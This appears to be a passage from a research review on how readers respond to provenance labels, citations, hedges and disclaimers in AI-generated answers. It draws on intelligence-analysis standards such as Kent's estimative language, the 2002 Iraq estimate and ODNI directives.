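This rate is much higher than the click rates because it measures something else. It leaves out everyone who read an answer and never replied, and it includes people who corrected the assistant because they already knew the answer was wrong. The data don't record whether anyone opened a source, and someone who asks "Are you sure?" is still relying on the system that may have made the mistake. One reviewer agreed with the model on about nine in ten of the replies it had marked as checking or challenging, but nobody measured how many such replies it missed.

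Much of the questioning occurred in a minority of conversations. Among conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users in the most skeptical tenth questioned more than 70% of the answers. About 14% of conversations that began with a request for technical help were in that group, compared with 5% of those that began with a writing task. People who ask for technical help often find out at once whether the answer works, which may explain part of the difference.

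Biswas and Lin also compared users' replies with the wording of the answers. After answers with hedges or other signs of uncertainty, the ratio of checking to accepting was 10% higher than after other answers, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 4% higher. These figures come closest to a test of labels written as words, since "this suggests" is a kind of hedge. The association is small, and people may not have noticed the hedges but doubted the answers for other reasons.

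### Stakes, trust and effort

Participants in Seymour's study said that whether they check depends on the stakes. Warren and colleagues tested the effect of subject matter by showing 5,151 people answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine. People were skeptical of medical answers whether or not the answers came with a confidence rating or a source. But the experiment measured what people thought of the answers, not whether they looked anything up.

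*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research relevant to assistants that organizations provide, such as customer service chatbots and medical assistants. It separates skepticism (recognizing that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). All 18 studies in its table examine reliance, while six examine verification and two examine skepticism. None of the reviewed studies compared subjects with higher and lower stakes, so the claim that people check more when more is at stake rests mostly on what people report about themselves.

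*The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that existing trust in chatbots was the strongest predictor of whether people checked an answer elsewhere, and those who trusted chatbots more checked less. Knowing more about chatbots didn't make people check more often, but it did make them more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. A label that invites checking may therefore have the least effect on the readers who trust the system most.

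Blanchard and colleagues conclude that features that make checking easier, such as source citations, have more reliable effects than general warnings that the AI can make mistakes. The way an interface displays its sources also affects the effort of checking. In *Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026), 372 people wrote a short essay with the help of a chat system and had to cite at least four of its sources. Each person used one of four interface designs. The table gives averages per person, out of about 26 citations seen.

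| Design | Where the source details are | Times the cursor passed over a source card | Times the person opened a source to read | Seconds spent reading sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsible list | Behind a button above the answer | 5 | 4.5 | 69 |
| Hover card | In a pop-up at the citation | 6 | 1.2 | 23 |
| Footer | Always visible below the answer | 26 | 2.2 | 41 |
| Sidebar | Always visible beside the citation | 33 | 2.6 | 52 |

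People hovered over source cards that were always visible at least four times as much as over hidden ones. Some of that hovering must be accidental, because a cursor crosses a large card on its way to something else. In all the designs, people opened few sources, even though the task required them to cite four. They opened the fewest with the hover card, perhaps because its preview of the source was enough.

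*Not All Transparency Is Equal* (He and Liu, 2025) describes an earlier experiment that had the same pattern without a rule about citing sources. The 394 participants hovered over source cards about 24 to 27 times each when the cards were always visible and 4 to 5 times when they weren't. Most people never clicked, and average clicks per person ranged from 0.32 with the hover card to 0.85 with the collapsible list.

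Marks in an answer can also direct people to what needs checking. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) varied how finely answers were marked for uncertainty, and this changed how often people clicked links and ran their own searches. People who saw uncertainty marked for the output as a whole checked less when the answer was correct than when it was wrong. One participant who saw a different kind of marking said they didn't check at all because the tool seemed to have summarized everything important.

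### Interfaces that link to the exact passage

A reader who follows a citation to a forty-page report still has to find the right line. In *Traceable Text* (2024), Kambhamettu, Flores and Head describe an interface that removes this step. It shows a generated summary beside its source and highlights the phrases in the summary that have a matching passage. When a reader points at a phrase such as "an abnormal heart sound" in the summary of a medical note, the interface highlights the clinician's abbreviated description in the original. If a phrase in the summary has no highlight, it may have no basis in the source.

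The researchers tested this with 21 people, most of them from a hospital's patient and family council, and analyzed the results of 20. The participants answered questions about medical notes whose GPT-4 summaries contained real errors. With the links, they got 70% of the answers right (roughly 28 of 40) in an average of 1.8 minutes. Without them, they got 12.5% right (roughly 5 of 40) in 2.9 minutes. When experts had already corrected the summaries, the scores were 90% with links and 75% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants were no more confident in their answers with the links than without them.

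Some of the errors contradicted the note, and others were *extrapolations*, claims that the note didn't entail but that weren't necessarily wrong. An extrapolation is often an unlabeled inference. The results combine both kinds of error, so we can't tell how much the links helped readers with inferences alone. Of the 159 links that medical experts reviewed, 129 were completely correct, 18 connected phrases that differed slightly in meaning, and 12 were wrong. A wrong link could make an unsupported claim look as if it had a source.

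*Attribution Gradients* (Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) presents a more elaborate interface for answers about scientific papers. When the reader clicks a sentence, the interface splits it into claims. For each claim, it counts the supporting and contradicting excerpts and separates papers that present the evidence themselves from papers that only cite it. The reader can then open an excerpt, highlighted in the original paper, with a short explanation of how it bears on the claim.

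Fifteen graduate and medical students each spent ten minutes reviewing a claim with this interface and ten minutes reviewing another with a tool for asking questions about the papers. Afterwards, they rewrote each claim from memory to match the evidence. A grader who didn't know which tool they had used for each claim gave the rewritten claims an average score of 4.00 with the new interface and 2.87 with the other tool. With the new interface, participants opened a median of 20 excerpts in the original papers.

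This study comes closer than the others to showing that readers use labels, because its interface labels each excerpt by how it relates to the claim. All 15 participants filtered the excerpts by these labels, and seven looked for evidence against the claim. But they had been told to review the evidence, and most had read more than 20 scientific papers. The system is also too slow for a real product, and the researchers had to look up some of the cited papers by hand. The study shows how motivated readers can use such labels, but it doesn't measure how many ordinary readers would.

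### Where to put a provenance label

A developer can put a label in the sentence, beside it, on a card that appears when the reader hovers, or behind a click. No study appears to have compared these options for provenance labels, so the following table uses the closest available measurements.

| Place | What the reader has to do | Closest measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the sentence | Read the sentence and recognize the words as a label | Slightly more checking after answers with uncertain wording |
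| Tag or color beside the sentence | Notice it and know what it means | Interviewees understood confidence labels in different ways |
| Card that appears on hovering | Move the cursor to the citation | Hover rate of about 22% for ChatGPT, the highest of nine systems |
| Panel or page behind a click | Click | Click rate of about 12% for ChatGPT, and about 1% of visits for AI Overviews |

If readers pay about as much attention to provenance labels as to citations, only a small minority will see a label that requires a click. Somewhat more will see a label on a hover card if they are using a computer, but phones have no cursor to hover with. Readers who never open the card see a plain sentence with a citation, the same thing they would see if the inference were presented as the source's own claim.

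A visible tag avoids this problem, but readers can misunderstand it. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight people and showed them confidence labels and percentages. Some took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right, and others took it to mean the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already verified the answer, so there was no need to check it. Readers could likewise think "paraphrased from B" means that somebody has confirmed the statement. A reader who hasn't seen "inferred" defined may take it as a sign of either care or doubt.

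Readers see a label that is written into the sentence, but they may not recognize it as a label. "The records suggest that Dr. Okafor approved the March trial" could mean that the records are tentative or that the model drew a conclusion from them. Readers also see similar phrases often. Biswas and Lin detected language that invokes research, reports or experts in 31.9% of answers, but found a web address in only 1.33%. The real gap is smaller, because their detector was right about two-thirds of the time and the saved conversations had lost some links. People who often read "research suggests" without a source to check may stop treating such phrases as information about sources, just as newspaper readers can miss a label that marks an article as opinion.

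Stating what the sources leave out can reduce the ambiguity, as in "No document states who approved the March trial, but A and B together imply that it was Dr. Okafor." This is longer than a tag, but readers don't need a key to understand it. It would be tedious in every sentence, so it suits the few conclusions that matter most to the answer.

An inexpensive experiment could test this reasoning. Researchers would give several groups the same answer, with the labels in the sentence for one group, beside it for another and on a hover card for a third. They would record which passages people opened, then ask them which statements came from the documents and which the model had inferred. A fourth group would see no labels, to measure how often readers can tell the difference without them.

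## What labels do to trust and reliance

A label that makes readers trust a sentence less is an improvement only if the sentence is wrong. Many studies of AI answers average people's ratings of how much they trust an answer, and that average can't show whether a label helped.

### Why average trust is the wrong measure

Imagine that readers judge 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, without a label or with one of two labels. (All the numbers are invented.)

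| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct decisions out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 80 | 60 | 120 |
| Label 1 | 60 | 40 | 120 |
| Label 2 | 75 | 35 | 140 |

Label 1 lowers acceptance by 20 points for both right and wrong answers. In a survey, people would appear much more careful, but they make only as many correct decisions as before, because they reject 20 more right answers along with 20 more wrong ones. Label 2 lowers average acceptance less and leads to 20 more correct decisions.

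The example flatters Label 1, because half of the answers are wrong. If 180 of the 200 are right, readers make 152 correct decisions without a label and 120 with Label 1. When a label lowers acceptance by *d* for every answer, and a share *p* of the answers is right, the share of correct decisions changes by

> *d* × (1 − 2*p*)

If a label makes readers less likely to accept answers, and by the same amount whether the answers are right or wrong, it causes more mistakes than it prevents whenever more than half of the answers are right. It can still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one. If it does *c* times as much harm, and *p* is the share of answers that are right, the label is worthwhile when *c*(1 − *p*) > *p*. With 90% right answers, *c* has to be above 9, which may be true of a drug dose but not of a film director's nationality.

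*Appropriate reliance* means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. *Over-reliance* is accepting wrong answers, and *under-reliance* is rejecting right ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured these behaviors. Raees and Papangelis warn that people may trust a system highly just because it agrees with them. Someone who accepts a right answer may also have known it already, so twenty of the experiments had people answer on their own before they saw the AI's answer. Seven studies reported that a feature improved appropriate reliance, five reported harm and six found no clear effect.

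### Sources and explanations

Citations and explanations both make an answer look better supported, but they affect reliance differently. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An invented assistant called Theta answered every question, and half of its answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links to web pages, some with both and some with neither.

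| Shown with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column averages the accuracy on right and wrong answers. People did badly without help because the researchers had picked questions that most people got wrong in a pilot study, so Theta's wrong answers sounded more plausible than its right ones.

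Explanations made people agree more with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10, and the two effects differed significantly (*p* = 0.002).

The same people rated how well each response justified its answer, from 1 to 7. Adding sources to a wrong answer raised the rating from 2.81 to 3.90, even though fewer people accepted the answer. Researchers who collected only the ratings would have concluded that sources make people more gullible.

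However, the sources in this experiment were real, relevant pages that mostly contained accurate information, and 45 participants wrote that they had overruled Theta when the links contradicted it. The benefit might disappear with bad sources, or with readers who never open them (189 of the 308 didn't open any).

Li and Aral (2025) tested the effect of bad links on trust in *Human Trust in AI Search*. In spring 2024, they showed 4,927 American adults nine answers from Google's AI search and asked them to rate each answer's accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness on 7-point scales. Everyone saw the same text, but only some groups saw links or other additions. Links raised the average rating by 0.09 points. In seven of the nine answers, the researchers sometimes replaced one link with a broken, irrelevant or invented one. This changed the rating by only 0.02 points,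 a difference that could easily be due to chance.

This result doesn't show that people ignore the quality of sources altogether, because one bad link among several is hard to notice. Li and Aral also didn't measure whether people told right answers from wrong ones. But links affected trust even when some of them were worthless. A label such as "paraphrased from B" could do the same, since it also refers to a source that most readers won't open.

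### Passages compared with a model's explanation

The experiment in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to checking a model's claims against a document. Each of the 162 participants judged 15 statements that a model had extracted from three articles about wildlife conservation. On average, 30% of the statements were wrong. To judge them, participants had the full article, its three most relevant paragraphs or an explanation written by a model.

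The groups with the article, the paragraphs and the explanation accepted 71.5%, 64.7% and 86.5% of the statements. Their accuracy was 85.7%, 83.1% and 80.8%, and these differences weren't statistically significant. The two sets of figures are enough to estimate how often each group accepted right and wrong statements. If *a* is the share of right statements accepted and *b* the share of wrong ones, then

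> acceptance = 0.7*a* + 0.3*b*

> accuracy = 0.7*a* + 0.3(1 − *b*)

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives *b* = (acceptance − accuracy + 0.3) ÷ 0.6. Here are the results, along with the accuracy each group would have had if half of the statements had been wrong.

| Group | Right statements accepted | Wrong statements accepted | Accuracy if half were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 91% | 26% | 82% |
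| Three paragraphs | 84% | 19% | 82% |
| Model's explanation | 98% | 60% | 69% |

The group given explanations accepted more than twice as many wrong statements as the group given the article. The standardized difference in how well the two groups spotted errors was 1.18, and researchers usually call 0.8 large. Overall accuracy showed little of this problem because only 30% of the statements were wrong.

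The group given paragraphs saw something similar to Label 1. They accepted both right and wrong statements 7 points less often than readers given the full article. The drop was largest for statements that summarized or listed information from several parts of an article, perhaps because the three paragraphs didn't contain everything needed to confirm them. A reader who sees only Source A beside "Dr. Okafor approved the March trial" might reject a valid deduction for the same reason.

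The explanations were unusually misleading, because the researchers had told the model to justify every statement, even the wrong ones, but told participants that a different AI would check each statement and explain whether it was correct. Still, a model that labels its own sentence is in a similar position, because it is explaining a claim it has already made. If it writes "inferred from A and B, because whoever approves a trial knows its risks", readers may notice the doubtful premise or take the added reason as further support. Showing readers the passages seems safer than showing them only an argument.

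### Highlights, hedges and disclaimers

Other cues flag weak claims. One group in Li and Aral's experiment saw colored highlights modeled on Gemini's double-check feature. Green marked statements with valid references, and orange marked claims that conflicted with evidence the researchers had found online. Some answers had both colors and others only orange. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points on average, nearly twice as much as links raised it.

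Trust was 0.34 points lower when answers had only orange highlights than when they had both orange and green. If participants saw about as many answers of each kind, the orange-only answers accounted for almost all of the average fall in trust. Li and Aral report a fall for both versions, but by this estimate it was close to zero when some of the text was green. People also spent less time on highlighted answers. The researchers had removed the links from these answers, so readers who saw an orange sentence had no link to open.

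Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured decisions instead of ratings. They gave 400 Americans two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and two photographs of jars whose contents they had to count by eye. People answered, read advice from GPT-4o and answered again. On the logic questions, the advice was wrong half the time. One group saw plain advice, and each of the others saw one change:

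- a standard disclaimer that reminded readers to verify the information;
- highlights on words to which the model had given a low probability (red below about 0.37, pink below about 0.61);
- an argument for the answer that didn't state the answer itself.

To compare the groups, the researchers counted only cases in which a person's first answer differed from the advice and calculated a ratio:

> share of right advice adopted ÷ share of wrong advice adopted

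On the logic questions, only the disclaimer raised this ratio significantly, and people who saw it did better with both right and wrong advice. The highlights and the implied answer helped people resist wrong advice but also seemed to make them reject more right advice. On the jar questions, nothing improved the ratio.

The ratio can rise even when decisions don't improve. Label 1 raises it from 1.33 (80 ÷ 60) to 1.5 (60 ÷ 40) without adding any correct decisions. In this experiment, no group's final accuracy differed significantly from that of the group given plain advice. Across all groups, accuracy on the logic questions rose from 36.0% before the advice to 46.1% after it. It would have reached 62.1% if people had always chosen the right answer when either they or the model had it.

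The disclaimer's success is also hard to explain by its content, since the same sentence followed both right and wrong advice. It may have made people read more carefully, but it worked on only one of the two tasks. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study in which a general warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how medical students used its diagnostic advice.

In the experiment by Warren and colleagues with 5,151 people, answers were labeled high or low confidence regardless of whether they were right. People rated high-confidence answers 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and low-confidence ones 3.62. The analysis found no sign that the label's effect depended on whether the answer was right, so a low-confidence label lowered the ratings of right answers about as much as wrong ones, as Label 1 does.

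These labels carried no information about correctness, so they couldn't have helped anyone. Right answers scored about 0.15 points higher than wrong ones, and high confidence added another 0.15. If the two effects add up, labels that were always accurate might have doubled the gap between right and wrong answers to about 0.30 points, which is still small on a 5-point scale.

Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer made a detectable difference to trust. But trust fell by 0.57 points after high-confidence labels and 0.41 points after low-confidence ones, averaged over right and wrong answers. A confident label on a wrong answer may therefore reduce trust in a system more than a cautious label on a right one.

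Readers are less likely to accept a wrong answer when they can see a specific fault in its explanation. Three of Theta's wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One put more than two thirds of South Americans in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Kim and colleagues found that people agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it didn't. The comparison is imperfect because it rests on only three contradictory explanations, and those questions may have been easier. But it suggests that figures or premises a reader can compare are more useful than a general sign of doubt.

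### What happens to the sentences without a mark

Marking some sentences can also change how readers see the others. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) named this the *implied truth effect* in a paper of that title on fake news. In an experiment with 5,271 people, warnings on some false headlines made those headlines a little less believable, but false headlines without a warning seemed more accurate than they did to people who saw no warnings at all. In a second experiment, with 1,568 people, the same pattern appeared in people's willingness to share the headlines. When the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified, the effect reversed slightly, because readers no longer had reason to assume that an unmarked headline had passed a check.

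The effect doesn't always appear. *Real Solutions for Fake News?* (Clayton, Blair and colleagues, 2020) found that tagging headlines "Disputed" or "Rated false" didn't change how accurate people thought the untagged headlines were. However, a general warning about misleading articles lowered belief in true headlines.

Marking some items as supported may lower trust in the unmarked ones. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants saw some answers with sources and others without. Of these participants, 29 wrote that they had rejected an answer because it had no sources, and one called missing links "a red flag".

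Suppose a model labels only its inferences. It writes 100 sentences, 30 of which are inferences, and labels 18 of those 30. Without labels, a sentence picked at random has a 30% chance of being an inference. With them, an unlabeled sentence has a 12 in 82 chance, or about 15%. Readers are right to consider an unlabeled sentence more likely to come from the sources, but if they assume the model labeled every inference, they will mistake the other 12 for statements from the sources.

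Labeling every sentence removes the ambiguity about unmarked text, as the "verified" tags did for headlines. It doesn't remove the 12 errors, though, because the model may label those sentences "paraphrased".

### Too many labels

Labeling every sentence can cause *alarm fatigue*, the habit of ignoring warnings that usually turn out to be unfounded. Bo and colleagues expected their disclaimer to lose its effect with long use, and thought it would work best for new users or short sessions.

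None of these experiments lasted long enough to test how people respond to labels they see regularly. Participants saw nine answers in about 14 minutes in Li and Aral's study, eight in about 15 minutes in Kim and colleagues' study, and only one in Warren and colleagues' study. An analyst who reads labeled reports every day may behave quite differently.

Provenance labels could be especially likely to cause fatigue because correctly labeled sentences are often true. Suppose an analyst reads 20 reports of 40 sentences each, and 22% of the sentences, or 176, are labeled "inferred". That is the share the decision procedure would have produced in VeriGray. If 90% of the inferences are right, an analyst who checked them all would find nothing wrong with about 158, and would probably stop checking well before the end.

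Bo and colleagues suggest showing a disclaimer only when errors are especially likely, or working it into the conversation so that it is less repetitive. Removing provenance labels from safe inferences would change what unlabeled sentences seem to mean, but a developer could make some labels less prominent. A small mark might be enough for "quoted" and "paraphrased" and for deductions from two short passages, while an inference with a doubtful premise could have the premise written out. Every sentence would still be labeled, and the difference in prominence would help readers focus on the risky ones.

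### Reading "inferred" as "wrong" and "paraphrased" as "verified"

A provenance label describes where a sentence comes from, but readers may mistake it for a judgment of whether the sentence is true. They can make the same mistake with Gemini's orange highlights, which also cover statements that the web doesn't mention. A reader who sees "inferred" could discount the deduction about the March trial, even though it is as reliable as the two sources behind it.

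"Paraphrased" could mislead in the other direction, if readers take it to mean that somebody has already compared the texts.

If readers understood the labels perfectly, "inferred" would change which sentences they check more than how much they trust the answer. Suppose an answer has 20 sentences, 5 of which are inferences, and that two of the inferences and one of the other sentences are wrong. A reader has time to check 5 sentences and will recognize any error in them. If they choose at random, they will find 0.75 of the 3 errors on average, compared with 2 if they check the sentences labeled "inferred". Their initial trust in the answer can be the same in both cases, so a survey taken before they start checking would not measure this benefit.

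### The experiment nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to have shown readers sentences labeled as quoted, paraphrased, inferred or the model's own knowledge and measured which ones they accepted. The 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues list tested other cues, such as warnings, highlights, explanations and sources. The results above therefore apply to provenance labels only by analogy.

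A direct test would need documents about invented people and events, like the Harwick trials, so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. Each answer would mix accurate and distorted paraphrases, valid and invalid inferences, and true and false statements from the model's own knowledge. It would also include exact quotations, some of them out of context. Readers would decide which sentences to include in a report, with a bonus for correct decisions and too little time to check everything. They could open the passages at any point. Researchers would assign them to one of five groups:

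| Group | What readers see | What it would test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Citations only | The baseline |
| 2 | Citations and four accurate labels | Whether labels improve decisions |
| 3 | The same, but with a fifth of the inferences labeled "paraphrased" | What false labels cost |
| 4 | Citations, with labels only on inferences | Whether unlabeled sentences gain credibility |
| 5 | Citations and a general reminder to check | Whether labels do more than a disclaimer |

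The main result would be the share of right sentences that readers accepted minus the share of wrong ones they accepted, calculated separately for each kind of sentence. If group 2 rejected more valid inferences than group 1 but no more invalid ones, its readers would be taking "inferred" to mean "wrong". If group 2 accepted more distorted paraphrases than group 1, its readers would be taking "paraphrased" to mean "verified". Afterward, the researchers could check whether readers had understood the labels by asking them which statements were stated in the documents.

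Detecting a 5-point change in the gap would take about 220 people per group, if each judged 12 right and 12 wrong sentences. This assumes acceptance rates near 70% and 30%, the usual 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and independent judgments. Since one person's judgments resemble each other, the required number is probably higher. Testing each kind of sentence separately would take several times as many judgments. Measuring fatigue would require some participants to return every day for a week or two, so that the researchers could compare the gap on the first and last days.

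## How intelligence analysis, journalism and law separate evidence from judgment

Intelligence analysts, journalists and lawyers often draw conclusions that aren't stated in their evidence, and each profession has rules for marking them. Some of these rules are decades old and have a record of failures. The best documented failure is the American intelligence estimate of October 2002 on Iraq's weapons.

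### Three statements about an airfield

Sherman Kent ran the board that produced the American government's main intelligence forecasts in the 1950s and 1960s. Kent (1964), in *Words of Estimative Probability*, describes an officer who presents the results of a reconnaissance flight over an unnamed country. The officer makes three statements:

1. A new airfield has appeared at a certain place, with a runway 10,000 feet long.
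2. The airfield is almost certainly for military use.
3. The country could extend the runways without much trouble, and it will probably do so eventually.

The first statement describes what the camera recorded. The second is a conclusion from other details in the photographs, such as parked military aircraft, and Kent thought this evidence made it about 90 percent certain. The third has almost no evidence to support it, since the country's leaders may not have decided yet. A labeling system would mark the first statement "paraphrased" and the other two "inferred", although a reader should trust the second much more than the third. To show such differences, Kent wanted every judgment to include a word for its probability.

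Kent had learned in 1951 that people could read such words very differently. An estimate that year called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility", and a State Department official asked Kent what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65-35 in favor of an attack, which startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording with him what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20-80 to 80-20.

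Kent's solution was a table that matched five grades of likelihood to ranges of odds. He reserved "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and he wanted writers to use it without modifiers such as "serious". Some colleagues, whom he nicknamed the poets, objected that artificial definitions gave language a false precision, and he gave up on an agreed vocabulary.

Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, published alongside Kent's essay, reports a survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers. They gave a percentage for each of 41 expressions, and Wark counted a consensus if at least 70% of the answers fell within 10 points of the most common one. Sixteen expressions met that standard. Among the analysts, 99% agreed on "almost certainly" and 90% on "probably", but only 58% agreed on "suggests", 53% on "possibly" and 51% on "indicates that". The policy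 officers tended to assign lower odds to the expressions than the analysts did. The survey was informal, and most of the expressions appeared without a sentence around them.

The American intelligence agencies now have an official scale in Directive 203, which sets the standards for their written analysis. The table compares this scale with Kent's ranges and the survey.

| Expression | Kent's table | Wark's survey (most common answer, give or take 10 points) | Directive 203 |
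|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 87–99% | 80–100% | 95–99% |
| Highly probable | 87–99% | 75–95% | 80–95% |
| Probable | 63–87% | 60–80% | 55–80% |
| Unlikely | 20–40% | 10–30% | 20–45% |
| Possible | No odds | No consensus | Not on the scale |

An analyst who puts an event at 40% should now call it "unlikely" or "improbable". A reader who used the word as Wark's respondents did would take it to mean between 10% and 30%. An official definition sets what the writer means, but readers who haven't seen it will use their own.

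The weak agreement on "suggests" and "indicates" matters for language models, which often use those words for their inferences. Kent also complained that the words don't reveal who drew the conclusion, and that writers who use them rarely explain what led them to it.

### The 2002 estimate on Iraq

A National Intelligence Estimate is the American intelligence agencies' most authoritative joint judgment on a question. The October 2002 estimate stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. After the invasion, investigators found no substantial stockpiles and no sign that Iraq had tried to resume the nuclear program after 1991. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, from an inquiry the president ordered, found that the estimate was right about little except the range of Iraq's missiles.

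The Senate Intelligence Committee's *U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) examined whether the prewar estimate matched the reports the analysts had at the time. Staff spent a year comparing the two and concluded that most of the estimate's major judgments went beyond the reports.

| Subject | What the reports supported | What the estimate stated |
|---|---|---|
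| Chemical and biological weapons | Iraq was able to make them, and it hadn't accounted for all its old stocks | Iraq "has chemical and biological weapons" |
| Nuclear program | Iraq was buying equipment that had both nuclear and conventional uses | Iraq "is reconstituting its nuclear program" |
| Small drones | Iraq was developing one | It was "probably intended to deliver biological warfare agents" |

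The committee would have accepted the judgment that Iraq *may* have kept weapons from before the 1991 war, but the estimate used "has" instead of "may have". The decision procedure for labels sends dropped hedges like this back for correction. The third row shows that including a hedge isn't enough. The estimate included the word "probably", but the committee received no report that the drone was meant to deliver such weapons. In a footnote, the Air Force called this a possible mission but thought others more likely, and the committee judged the footnote closer to the evidence.

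The most important piece of nuclear evidence was a set of aluminum tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. Most agencies concluded that the tubes must be for uranium centrifuges, because they could be used that way and Iraq was good at hiding its nuclear work. This assumes that Iraq would use the tubes for the most alarming purpose they could serve. The assumption looks doubtful once it is written out, because the tubes had exactly the same dimensions and material as tubes in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts treated this as a cover story. The WMD Commission traced such errors to a reasonable hypothesis that had hardened into a presumption, so that analysts began to count evidence against it as evidence for it.

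### Judgments built on judgments

The Senate Intelligence Committee also found that analysts had based judgments on earlier judgments without carrying the doubts forward. It called this *layering*. The clearest example was the claim that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons and had stockpiled as much as 500 metric tons of chemical agent:

1. Analysts treated the presence of a particular tanker truck as a possible sign of chemical or biological weapons activity.
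2. From that, they judged that Iraq might have been moving chemical weapons in the spring of 2002.
3. Largely from that, they judged that Iraq had resumed production and added to its stocks.

A reader saw only the last step. Suppose each step had a 70% chance of being right, given the one before, and nothing else supported the conclusion. The conclusion would then have a probability of

> 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34

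but an analyst who took step 2 as established would put it at 0.7. Kent had noticed the same arithmetic within a single phrase. If "we believe" means 75% and "likely" means 75%, then "we believe it likely" ought to mean about 56%. He decided that in practice only "likely" should count.

A model that writes from its own notes or earlier paragraphs can produce layers in the same way. This is one reason for its labels to name any earlier sentence a conclusion depends on.

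Repeated reports caused a related error. Nearly all the agencies' information about Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons plants came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. The WMD Commission pointed out that daily reports on one topic can seem to confirm each other even when they all come from one source. A model's answer would have the same effect if it separately cited ten web pages that copied the same press release.

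### Doubts that disappeared when others repeated the claim

Some of the judgments came with caveats and probabilities, but according to the Carnegie Endowment (2004), officials left these out when they repeated the assessments in public. The Arms Control Association's *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe* describes a later Senate report that also found the administration's statements more certain than the intelligence behind them.

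Provenance labels would be easy to lose in the same way. Someone who copies a sentence from an answer into an email will usually leave behind its colored tag or hover card, and the recipient will see a plain statement of fact. Kent's office faced this problem when it had to publish tables of guesses about a foreign country's future nuclear weapons. It printed a warning in red across the tables in case somebody separated them from the cautionary text. A model could similarly put the label in the wording of its most important inferences.

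### The rules after Iraq

The September 11 attacks and the Iraq estimate led Congress to pass a law in 2004 that requires regular evaluation of intelligence analysis, including whether analysts properly express uncertainty. The first version of Directive 203 put this into practice in 2007 (National Intelligence University, 2024). The Iraq estimate had used terms for confidence without explaining them. Under the directive, analysts had to explain the basis for their confidence.

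The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, issued the present version of its *Analytic Standards* in 2015. The third of the document's nine tradecraft standards is the closest official equivalent of provenance labeling. It requires analysts to distinguish clearly between the underlying intelligence information and their own assumptions and judgments. An assumption is a supposition that frames or supports an argument, and a judgment is a conclusion based on information, analysis and assumptions.

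Under the four labels, the directive's "information" covers both quoted and paraphrased statements, and a judgment is an inference. The directive has no category for the analyst's own knowledge, though it lists understanding of the topic as a possible basis for confidence. It prescribes no tag or format, so analysts have to make the distinction in their wording.

The directive gives a rule for which assumptions to state: those that are the "linchpin" of an argument or that fill an important gap in the information. Analysts should also explain what would follow if the assumption were wrong, and where appropriate name signs that would change their judgment. Under those rules, the inference about the risks would look something like this:

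> Dr. Okafor probably knew the risks of the March trial. This assumes she read the risk assessment before approving the trial. If she signed without reading it, the records do not show what she knew. A dated comment by her on the assessment would strengthen the judgment.

That is far too long for every inference, but the linchpin rule helps keep a model from stating a harmless assumption and leaving out the doubtful one. The model or a checker can test whether the conclusion would hold without each premise. The conclusion also depends on "Harwick means the Harwick site", so the checker must also consider whether a careful reader could doubt the premise.

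The directive separates the likelihood of an event from confidence, which is how good the evidence and reasoning are. To avoid confusion, analysts must not combine the two in one sentence. A provenance label indicates neither, so a developer shouldn't use "inferred" to mean "low confidence". Kent's second statement about the airfield, for example, was an inference that he rated at about 90%.

Under the standards, analysts should also present every judgment that would be useful and shouldn't avoid difficult ones to reduce the risk of being wrong.

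### A citation for each source that a judgment depends on

A separate ODNI directive, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (number 206), requires analysts to add a numbered endnote whenever the text cites a source directly or a specific judgment depends on one. Background reading that doesn't affect the analysis goes in an optional second list.

The rule covers only sources that contributed to the judgment. A report that an analyst finds afterward and that agrees with the judgment doesn't belong on the first list unless the judgment depends on it. Analysts can follow the rule only as far as they know what influenced them, and people don't always know that either. But an analyst has at least read the reports before writing, whereas a system that adds citations after finishing an answer may cite pages that played no part in it.

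Directive 206 also covers conclusions that two sources support only together. If a reader who opened a cited report wouldn't see its relevance, the analyst has to explain it in the text. The directive's own example is a source that makes sense only alongside another. For "Dr. Okafor approved the March trial", the note on Source B would have to explain that B places the trial at Harwick and A covers every trial there.

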